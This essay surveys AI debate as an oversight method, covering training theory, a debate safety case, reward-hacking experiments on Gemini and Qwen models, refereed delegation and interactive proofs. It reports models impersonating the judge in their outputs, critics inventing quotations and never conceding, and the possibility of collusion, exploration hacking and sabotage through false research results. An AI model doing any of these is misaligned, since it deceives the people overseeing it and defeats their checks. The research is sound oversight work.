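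Debate's apparent lead over the other games means little, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the honest side half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore close to no oversight at all. It is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the debate experiment were only 274 points apart. The fitted lines may not hold beyond that range, so the estimate is only a reason for caution about large gaps.

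The studies led by Engels, Carro and Elasky each used the same model for both debaters, so they don't show what happens when the liar is more capable than the honest debater, a danger Irving and colleagues identified in 2018. Even with the same model, the two sides may not be equally strong on every question. Engels and colleagues point out that a model may argue for some positions better than others, whether or not they are true.

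## Training: whether an honest debater appears at all

The theorems show that the debater on the true side has a winning strategy. A developer also needs a model that can play it and a training process that leads the model to do so. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method in which a model improves by arguing against itself, but for years most experiments used debaters that did not learn from winning or losing.

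### Why training can miss an honest equilibrium

In training, the model plays a batch of debates, an algorithm makes the winning moves slightly more likely, and the process repeats. It doesn't search for an equilibrium directly, so it may reach the honest equilibrium, settle into some other stable pattern, or never settle.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Alice answers a single yes-or-no question and gives one of two arguments, and Bob replies "yes" or "no". If Alice uses the sound argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge accepts Bob's reply. Alice knows neither the answer nor which argument is sound, so she picks a combination of answer and argument at random, keeps it while it wins, and tries another when it loses.

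If Bob always contradicts her, every combination loses except the right answer with the sound argument, and she finds that one after an average of 1.5 losses. But if Bob always agrees with her, a wrong answer with the unsound argument wins every time, and she gets stuck on it in a third of cases.

Bob's strategy is no worse than any other when judged by its worst case, because an Alice who already has the sound argument beats every strategy he could use. The paper therefore recommends minimising regret, which counts only the defeats Bob could have avoided.

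In another example, opposing debaters who both minimise their worst-case regret can still answer half the questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The paper takes this as a reason to explore training with cooperating debaters. But its cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, and a developer who could give models that goal would hardly need debate.

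Wrong verdicts also cause unusually many mistakes in this model. In ordinary online learning, where the learner gets a label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes over a long run. In debate, if the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some classes of questions k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. The debaters see only verdicts on particular debates, never the right answers, so they have little information for correcting a wrong verdict.

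These examples are all artificial. They show that training may not find honesty even if honesty is an equilibrium, but they don't show how often training fails in practice.

### Unequal roles, shared mistakes and missing objections

Irving and colleagues wanted one model to play both sides so that the debaters would be equally strong. This gives the debaters the same knowledge, but their roles can still be unequal. If Alice writes a solution for Bob to criticise, it has to withstand whichever criticism he chooses after reading it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about Google DeepMind's experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conclude that this gives Bob a clear advantage, at least with their judge.

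Two copies of one model also have the same gaps, so an objection that neither can answer may defeat a true claim. If both copies believe the same falsehood, they may agree on it. Neither then earns more reward than the other, so training has no signal to correct the error.

Collusion is a different problem, in which the model could object to a lie but doesn't. The game is zero-sum, so when one model plays both sides, its total reward is the same whether Bob attacks a lie or lets it pass. A colluding model could therefore let the lie pass without losing any total reward. Training works against this by adjusting each role separately. When Bob exposes the lie, he gets more reward than usual in that role and becomes more likely to do it again.

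That only works if Bob sometimes exposes the lie. If a model would produce the decisive objection once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 debates has about a 10% chance of containing it. A model might also avoid the objection on purpose so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They think models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to begin debate training while the models are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and to maintain the incentives against collusion from then on.

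### The safety case, premise by premise

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would need to show to rely on debate training. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. "Honest" here just means giving correct answers.

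| Premise | Evidence | What it does for the honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Efficient models exist that play close to the equilibrium | a mathematical proof | makes an able honest debater possible |
| 1b. Training has settled | rewards level off and outputs look reasonable | shows that learning has stopped somewhere |
| 1c. It has settled close to the global equilibrium | weak theoretical evidence and no exploration guarantee yet | makes the trained model that debater |
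| 2a. At equilibrium, answers match those of the full argument tree, apart from small errors | a proof that covers obfuscated arguments | makes equilibrium play honest |
| 2b. The full tree gives mostly true answers, even with small errors | theory and trial debates, but nothing yet for stability | makes "honest" mean correct |
| 3. The error rate stays low during use | debate training continues after deployment | keeps the debater honest |
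| 4. The remaining errors cannot do unacceptable harm | limits on what the agent can reach | nothing, but makes some dishonesty tolerable |

The argument gets its honest debater from premises 1a to 2b, and it depends most on 1c. Training has reached a local equilibrium when no small change to either debater would improve that debater's results, and a global equilibrium when no change of any size would. If Bob never uses his best objection, training could still be at a local equilibrium, but far from a global one.

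Buhl and colleagues break 1c down further. First, training must be able to find the equilibrium in a realistic time. Their evidence is that efficient methods exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that, and they worry that a model may struggle to turn intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments. Second, they assume that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from finding the equilibrium, an assumption they call "mostly a hunch". Third, the developer must rule out exploration hacking, which they say nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

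To check whether a debater is holding back, a developer could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or sample many answers from a trusted model to see what the debater should have been able to find. The developer could also freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But her reward would also barely fall if Bob were holding back, so this test needs its own guarantees that Bob explores enough.

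This approach is attractive partly because the developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming. It only matters whether the model is passing up reward, which is much easier to state. But a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that exploration guarantees are much less useful when the reward is unreliable, so 1c and 2b both have to hold.

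Premise 3 is included because a model that debated honestly in training may behave differently in use. The developers keep running debates on the agent's actions and retraining it. For the final paper, they train a copy of the model as a checker, run several debates on the paper, and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, three debates would cut that to 0.1%. Debates between copies of one model before the same judge are unlikely to be close to independent, so the real reduction would be smaller.

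Premise 4 is deliberately pessimistic. Since nobody can tell where the judge will fail, Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a maximally capable adversary had chosen it, and argue that the agent still couldn't do enough damage in a few steps. This argument works for a research agent in a sealed datacentre, but not where a single error could be disastrous. Even for the sealed datacentre, they don't think a developer could make a strong case today.

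### Fighting on after a lie

The scoring rule affects which equilibria exist. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that zero-sum scoring gives a debater who has lied a reason to keep lying. If only the final verdict counts, further lies cannot worsen the score of a debater who is already losing.

Demski's alternative is to score every turn. The judge considers each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater loses no points for conceding.

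To see why the penalty is 2, suppose Bob has just refuted Alice's lie. She can concede or tell another lie that convinces the judge for the moment. The new lie earns her 1 point, but she incurs the penalty when Bob refutes it, unless the debate ends first. Let p be the chance that the debate ends after any given turn. With a penalty of 1, the new lie is worth 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so it is always better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative if p is below one half. When p is 10%, lying again gains her 0.1 points on average under the zero-sum rule and loses her 0.8 under Demski's.

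The same penalty can keep an honest debater silent. If Bob points out a lie and Alice answers with a false but convincing reply, Bob loses 2 points. Leaving p aside, he should speak up only if the chance of such a reply is below one half. Otherwise, Alice can open with a lie and Bob will concede.

Vojtěch Kovařík had already warned against this sort of change in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*. Suppose Bob notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. He should mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but he does better to keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose.

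Rohin Shah raised a deeper objection in the comments on Demski's essay. If every argument, even an honest one, has a reply that convinces the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. But if honest arguments eventually leave the opponent with no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest side wins under zero-sum scoring too.

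Demski conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer the new payoffs, but hoped that training could still reach the honest equilibrium first. Even if convincing lies always exist, they might be harder to find than honest refutations. Whether they are depends on how models search, which only training experiments can settle.

### Rewarding the solver and the critic

Early training experiments did not let debaters choose which answer to defend. Anthropic (2023) described a set-up in which debaters and judge learn together, and a debate can stay undecided if neither side makes a complete case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a language model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that debate was the only method the team tested in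 which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. But the experimenters assigned the sides, so the model practised defending a wrong answer half the time. The result is encouraging about judges' accuracy, but it has little bearing on whether training makes a model choose the truth.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the training reward. Its usual weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to please the judge instead of doing the task.

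The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge stayed the same throughout and did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. They compared this method with training Alice on the judge's votes alone and with training her on the correct answers.

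With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob's critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. Debate raised the peak by only two percentage points, and the comparison rests on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The stability matters more than the higher peak. On questions without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that doesn't decline after its peak is far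 more useful.

The debate runs stopped improving about 40% of the way through. Kenton and colleagues checked this by playing earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, and found that neither clearly improved after this point. Alice and Bob did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies either. The researchers don't know why training stalled below the level reached with correct answers.

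They also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training removed this behaviour, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. That is encouraging for anyone worried about models that start out dishonest, but Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. A model following a dishonest prompt still gives some correct answers, which training can reward, while a model deliberately hiding its ability might not give any.

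### The critic learns to win, too

Bob's instructions were to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. He behaved the same way under different instructions that asked for the strongest case against Alice. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems.

Bob's critiques had a word limit in this experiment. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it here, but they also prevent Bob from properly explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs explained.

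Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very concerned about Bob's dishonesty. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and say he may lie as long as Alice's answer comes out right. The theorems also allow Bob to lie, but only if the judge applies the rules correctly. In the runs without a word limit, long critiques swayed the judge.

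Weakening the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words made the problem worse. Bob began inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell reasonably well whether her solution was right. But when his task was to persuade the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too stubborn. A debater who knows the truth may therefore still lack a winning argument, even when nobody has obfuscated anything.

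Another team ran a similar experiment in July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The team trained Qwen3-30B on school competition problems and used the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as one of its judges. Solutions became more accurate, and with the weak judge their final accuracy was between the results of training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. But the judge got worse, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates with two critiques, the critic learned to say the solution appeared correct in the first and then condemn it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

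The solutions could improve while the verdicts deteriorated because training only needs better solutions to do somewhat better than worse ones. Even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, they can still be more likely to be accepted than incorrect ones. These results came from a single run per condition, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Both experiments used one or a few rounds of criticism and did not split the solution into subclaims, so neither tested the recursive protocols in the theorems.

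Much as Demski would expect, these critics kept arguing when they should have conceded. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (2025) attributes similar behaviour, which it calls debate hacking, to zero-sum scoring and proposes collaboration instead. Softer scoring may not solve the problem. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, the results were no better than without a critic. Carro and colleagues reviewed this work in October 2026 and still considered exploitation of the judge an open problem.

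### Does the critic need training?

The theory relies on an opponent who gets better as Alice does. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, tested whether the opponent's improvement matters. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with the judge. The group used selection because training models is expensive. Selecting more strictly stands in for training longer, and the researchers could do it separately for each side.

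On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made accuracy fall, much as reward hacking does in training. Adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the critic's strongest critiques instead of typical ones made almost no further difference on programming problems, formal proofs or visual puzzles, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in their preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. They concluded that training Bob alongside Alice is essential. Neither result is strong evidence yet.

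Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 questions, and its judge scored each debate without reasoning first. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with a fixed critic. Selection also can't reproduce tricks that a model learns on one problem and carries over to others, such as impersonating the judge. If a fixed critic turns out to be enough, debate may be useful for reasons that have little to do with its equilibrium.

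### The first attempt at prover-estimator training

Guan and Hou were the first to try to train models for prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and small Llama models with one, three or eight billion parameters. A stronger model judged the final subclaims.

As the theory recommends, Bob learned faster than Alice. He received an update every iteration, and she received one every fifth iteration. His updates used the Brier score, the average squared difference between his probabilities and the correct answers (0 or 1), so always answering 50% scores 0.25. Training him on the correct answers gave him more help than the protocol does, since in a real debate nobody could tell him the right answers to the subclaims.

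Neither side learned much. Bob's accuracy hovered around 60% without a clear trend. Alice's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and her behaviour barely moved from where it began. Guan and Hou match the failures to the assumptions of the theory:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | his scores fluctuated without consistent improvement |
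| Alice's splits are stable | her subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each side plays close to its best reply | Alice hardly changed, and her reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final rulings are reliable | rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

The failures made one another worse. When Alice's subclaims made little sense, the final rulings became noisier, so Bob had worse information to learn from and Alice had no consistent errors to exploit.

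Guan and Hou conclude that the mismatch between incentives and learning is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't support that. A model that can't yet split a claim into relevant parts isn't yet able to play the debate game, so its failure is weak evidence about what a capable model would eventually learn. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the tests included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to run 120 iterations. Their practical advice seems sound. They recommend making the final rulings reliable, teaching Bob calibration on coherent subclaims, and only then letting the two sides learn against each other.

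### What a correct verdict leaves open

Suppose training works, and the debater on the true side always wins. Holland and colleagues point out that a true answer usually has many winning arguments, so this debater can still choose which true claims to make, in what order, and how to frame them.

In the vacation debate, Bob might win for Bali with accurate arguments that all happen to mention the same airline. The judge picks the right destination but also ends up thinking better of the airline, even though nobody asked about it and Alice had no reason to dispute the mentions. To catch this, the overseer has to examine the whole exchange as well as the verdict.

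## Many provers, one of them honest: refereed delegation of computation

In refereed delegation of computation, a client with a weak computer sends the same program to several powerful servers, which may return different answers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave a protocol that provably lets the client find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, meaning that it runs the program as written and follows the protocol. The client doesn't need to know which server is honest, and any number of the others can lie. The method adapts complexity theory's model of competing provers for practical use in cloud computing, and engineers have built working systems on its guarantee.

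A majority vote would be simpler, but it fails when the liars outnumber the honest servers. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each of five servers, independently of the others. The attacker then controls a majority about once in 117 cases, but all five only once in 100,000. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) points out that refereed delegation has to work even if every server gives a different answer.

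### Finding the first difference by halving

Suppose the program takes a million steps and two servers report different results. Both began in the same state, meaning the same contents of memory, so there must be a first step after which their states differ. The client finds it by asking both servers for their state halfway through. If they agree there, the first difference comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. In this example, the dishonest server cheats at step 700,001:

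| Question | State requested after step | Do the servers agree? | The first difference lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | yes | 500,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | no | 500,000 and 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | yes | 625,000 and 750,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 700,001 | no | 699,999 and 700,001 |
| 20 | 700,000 | yes | 700,000 and 700,001 |

The client now carries out step 700,001 itself and sees which server got it wrong. Twenty questions are always enough for a million steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and 30 are enough for a billion.

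The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), proves this for every efficiently computable function. It also describes a prototype, Quin, that handled Windows programs on live cloud servers.

### Why the servers send hashes

A program's state can fill gigabytes, so the servers send a short hash of it instead. The protocol needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The client can then treat two states as identical if their hashes match.

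The hash also commits the server to its state. Without it, the cheating server could wait until the client was about to check step 700,001 and then claim that some memory cell had held a 7 instead of a 3, so that its next state would follow correctly. But the server has already given a hash for the state after step 700,000, and it can't find a different state with the same hash.

The client can check the last step without seeing the whole state. Each server splits its memory into small units called words, hashes each word, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To prove what one word contained, the server sends the word and one further hash for each level of this tree. For a memory of about a billion words, that is 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. A single instruction reads or changes only a few words, so the client needs only a few of these proofs to check it.

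This guarantee depends on the liar being unable to break the hash function, whereas doubly-efficient debate allows the liar unlimited computing power. *Refereed delegation of computation* also gives a one-round protocol without this weakness, but only for problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

### One honest server among hundreds

With N servers, the client can hold a series of contests, each time matching the previous winner against a server with a different answer. When two dishonest servers compete, at least one is eliminated. The honest server never loses, so its answer is the only one left after at most N − 1 contests.

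A knockout tournament would be faster, since 301 servers need only nine rounds. But Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain that the obvious version fails. A liar can report the right final answer and then lose its contest on purpose. The client can't discard that answer, because the honest server gave it too, and it can't let one server represent all those that agree. If the client lets servers with the same answer dispute the intermediate states among themselves, the liars can force it to check every step of the program.

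They solve this by having each server commit to its entire history at the start, using a single hash built from the hashes of all its states. Servers that submit the same hash form a team, and any member can answer for it. The client checks each answer against the team's hash, so it will reject a false answer from a saboteur on the honest server's team. If the saboteur stays silent, the honest server can answer instead.

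In Nehab and Teixeira's largest test, one honest machine won against 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a calculation of household electricity bills that took about ten billion instructions. The tournament took 128 minutes with every participant sharing one computer, and they estimate it would take 72 minutes if each had its own processor core. Hashing the history increased the time for the calculation itself from 109 to 250 seconds.

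### Why a liar cannot obfuscate

The honest server can always find where the liar went wrong. The program is fixed and deterministic, so each step has exactly one correct result, which the honest server has already computed. At every midpoint, it can compare the liar's state with its own.

In the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, Alice split the question in a way that left both debaters unable to find the error. A dishonest server can't choose how to split the computation, because the client's program determines the steps. If that program searched for the factors one by one, neither server could finish it, and the honest one would have no correct history to defend. Refereed delegation avoids obfuscation by covering only computations that the honest server can complete.

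Refereed delegation also removes a difficulty with the phrase "one honest debater". In AI debate, whichever side is right has the winning strategy, so both debaters need to be capable. The honest server in refereed delegation is always right because it has run the program, so one reliable server can protect the client on every question, however incompetent the others are.

Making a program deterministic may take engineering work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers could disagree, and the client would wrongly conclude that one of them had cheated. Arun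 and colleagues wrote software that forces the same order on every chip. The software made a small Llama language model about 60% slower.

The client first finds the training step where the servers diverge, then the single operation within that step. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. However, if every server lies, the client accepts a wrong result.

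Refereed delegation can prove that a company trained a model on the agreed data, or that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not that the answer is true. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how two competing provers, one of them honest, could help a client judge the quality of a model it can't look inside, and notes that the known delegation protocols don't seem to apply directly.

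### What the honest party needs besides honesty

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, shows what else the guarantee requires. Ethereum doesn't rerun Arbitrum's transactions. About once an hour, a participant posts a claim about their result on Ethereum, and anyone has about seven days to dispute it. The parties then narrow their disagreement to a block of transactions and eventually to one instruction, which Ethereum checks (Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*). An attacker who got a false claim accepted might be able to steal everything users have deposited, about $10 billion according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

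The current dispute protocol, BoLD, has been running since February 2025. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) assumes that Ethereum eventually processes every transaction correctly and that at least one honest party takes part, which is more demanding than it sounds.

*Looking for Attention* (2025) observes that the approach depends on at least one honest and diligent participant monitoring the system. Monitoring costs little beyond the hardware, but it earns nothing while nobody cheats, so everyone may leave it to someone else. Arbitrum's documentation acknowledges this problem and suggests that later versions could reward participants for proving that they checked.

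The watcher also needs money. To post a rival claim, it must put down a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $9.2 million at the price the documentation uses. Later stages of the dispute require further bonds of 555 and 79 ether. The honest side gets all of this back, but it must have the money when each bond is due. Several people can pool their funds, but a watcher with no money or allies can only alert others. The bonds are high because a dispute delays everyone's withdrawals. Arbitrum estimated in October 2024 that an extra week's delay could cost users $3.27 million.

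The honest party's moves also have to reach Ethereum in time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that the honest side may need to post about 60 transactions during the challenge week, when Ethereum produces about 50,000 blocks. That is plenty of room unless an attacker pays to keep those transactions out. With $10 billion to gain, an attacker could spend almost $200,000 on every block and still make a profit. Alvarez and colleagues set the deadlines to allow for about a week of censorship in total. If the censorship lasted longer, the honest party could run out of time without making a mistake.

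Finally, the honest party has to outlast many false challenges. In Arbitrum's original system, an attacker could post one false claim and use other accounts to back the true one. Those accounts would challenge the false claim one at a time and lose as slowly as possible. With ten accounts and a one-week challenge period, the attacker could delay the result for about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a small group of approved parties take part.

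BoLD closes this loophole by making participants commit to the whole history, much as Nehab and Teixeira do. If one honest party goes offline, another can continue from its last move, and every dispute ends within two challenge periods. But false claims still cost the defenders money. Arbitrum chose the bonds so that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require a bond of a million ether, which would keep out most honest parties as well.

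A debater can fail in similar ways. If a developer runs the critic on only some of a model's answers, the critic can't object to the rest. Under a tight word limit, like the one in Google DeepMind's training experiment, an honest critic could know exactly where the mistake is and still lose.

### When the last step needs a person

Refereed delegation works because the client can redo the disputed step and get the one correct result. If the step involves asking a person whether a study has a clear flaw, two honest servers may ask different people and get different answers. Asking a third person doesn't show that either server lied. Doubly-efficient debate extends the method to programs with such steps, but it may need enormous samples of human answers.

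Irving and colleagues hoped that a person could sometimes make the final check almost mechanically. In their example, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms the judge has never heard. Both debaters accept that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies only that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that its uniqueness follows from what she has accepted, and rules against her. She can't reject an earlier statement instead, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

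This resembles the search for the first step on which two servers differ. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise. Such arguments may have no final step that a person can check by following rules.

Adding more debaters doesn't solve this. The 2018 paper describes a version of debate with a new pair of agents at each step, in which the judge decides which member of each pair did better. An agent then has no reason to defend a lie told earlier by its own side. But the judge has to evaluate statements in the middle of the debate, which may be much harder than picking the overall winner. The extra agents also don't serve as backups the way the servers do, because an honest agent at one step can't replace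 a dishonest one at another.

A knockout tournament between AI debaters would be closer to refereed delegation, but the honest debater would have to win every round. When human answers vary, doubly-efficient debate guarantees the honest debater at least a 60% chance of winning each debate. If its chance were exactly 60%, it would win nine rounds in a row about 1% of the time. Deciding each round by a majority of 130 debates would raise that to about 91%.

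## One untrusted prover and no honest opponent

Debate needs a capable debater on the true side, and refereed delegation needs one honest server. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions one powerful prover, Alice, and decides whether to believe her claim without an honest opponent's help. The verifier can toss coins, so Alice can't predict its questions.

Completeness still requires Alice to be able and willing to prove true claims, but soundness no longer depends on an honest party. Soundness requires that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability, so it protects the verifier even if every available AI system is lying.

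Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Shamir (1992) with the theorem IP=PSPACE. It means that interactive proofs can settle the same questions as debate before a polynomial-time judge, so adding a second debater does not extend the set of questions that can be settled.

### Random numbers in place of an opponent

In the debate about counting primes, Bob had to know which half of the range contained Alice's error. An interactive proof instead spreads the error so widely that a random question will almost certainly expose it.

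In a small example, two switches, x and y, are each set to 0 or 1, and the task is to count the settings in which "x or y" is true. There are three, but Alice claims four. The verifier rewrites "x or y" as the formula g(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. The formula also has a value at x = 37, although no switch has that setting. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100.

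1. Alice has to give a formula in x for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The right formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support her claim of 4, she gives 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 37. Alice's formula gives 75 and the right one gives 38, so she now has to defend a false value for g(37, 0) + g(37, 1).
3. She has to give a formula for g(37, y). She gives 37 + y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75.
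4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5. Her formula gives 42. The verifier works out g(37, 5) itself, gets 59, and rejects her claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula has at most a 1 in 101 chance of agreeing with the right one at each random number. Alice therefore avoids detection less than 2% of the time, and a larger range of numbers makes her chance negligible. Each extra switch adds one round, and the verifier still evaluates g only once. The proof of IP=PSPACE uses a more elaborate version of this method.

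### Why the method fails with human judgement

In the last step, the verifier had to evaluate g at x = 37. Suppose g were instead a lawyer's opinion on whether a contract is sound, with x = 1 if the contract includes a certain clause and x = 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can answer for 0 and 1, but no contract corresponds to 37.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (1994) and Fortnow (1994) for the finding that IP=PSPACE and related theorems become false when the computation can consult a black-box oracle. With a random oracle, there are almost certainly questions that a computer can settle using polynomial memory but whose answers no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier.

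Debate's PSPACE theorem does relativise, because the debaters' statements correspond directly to the "there is" and "for every" in the formula, and the judge asks the oracle only ordinary questions about the finished debate.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the UK AISI alignment team's view that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The argument is that overseers can ask a person questions but can't write the person's judgement as a circuit, let alone extend that circuit from inputs of 0 and 1 to other numbers, such as 37.

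This rule of thumb is sensible but has exceptions. Algebraic methods still work when a program can check the answers, as in formal mathematics. They would also work if a developer replaced the person with a reward model, because the model's code is available, but the proof would then be about the reward model's answers, including its mistakes. Relativising is also not sufficient for safety. An oracle can represent human judgement, but it doesn't capture the limits on what the AI systems can work out, and those limits make obfuscated arguments possible.

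### A liar who changes one answer

A cleverer proof method would not remove the problem in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied programs that consult a random oracle ("ROM" means "random oracle model"). They proved that some programs of t steps have no single-prover protocol in which the number of oracle queries the verifier makes grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and even if a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

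Suppose a program asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question and reports whether an odd number said "yes". Alice picks one person at random and pretends that this person gave the opposite answer. Otherwise, she behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that were true. The verifier has to accept honest provers, so it can catch her only by asking that person. If it asks 100 people, it has a 10% chance of catching her.

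With an honest opponent, the verifier needs to ask only one question. Bob names the person to ask, the verifier asks them, and Alice loses. The second debater helps mainly by knowing which answer to check, so the verifier can check a result that depends on every answer.

### Checking robust computations at random

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI models with equal abilities and the right incentives to debate, and that at least one of them must be truthful. They find the last requirement particularly worrying. This is reasonable, because nobody can yet guarantee that training produces a truthful debater.

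The impossibility result applies to computations in general, so Chen and colleagues look for special cases. They call a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. If a changed answer leads the program to make different queries later, correct answers to those queries don't count as changes.

If Alice reports the wrong output for a robust computation, more than a share ε of her answers must be false, and the verifier can find one by checking at random. If ε is 1%, the chance that 300 random checks all miss is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The verifier catches her at least 95% of the time, whether the program has a million questions or a billion.

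The verifier also has to confirm, without rerunning the program, that Alice's answers lead to the output she reports. Once she has fixed a list of all the human answers, the rest of the program is an ordinary calculation on that list. Existing algebraic proof methods can verify this calculation, while people see only ordinary questions.

### Making Alice commit to her answers

Random checks work only if Alice fixes her answers before she learns which ones the verifier will check. In one protocol, she sends a hash of her whole list of answers, as the servers did in refereed delegation. She then uses a short cryptographic proof, due to Kilian (1992), to show that the list behind the hash gives the output she claims. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, or 200 when ε is 1%, and asks the oracle those questions directly. The protocol assumes that Alice can't break the hash function.

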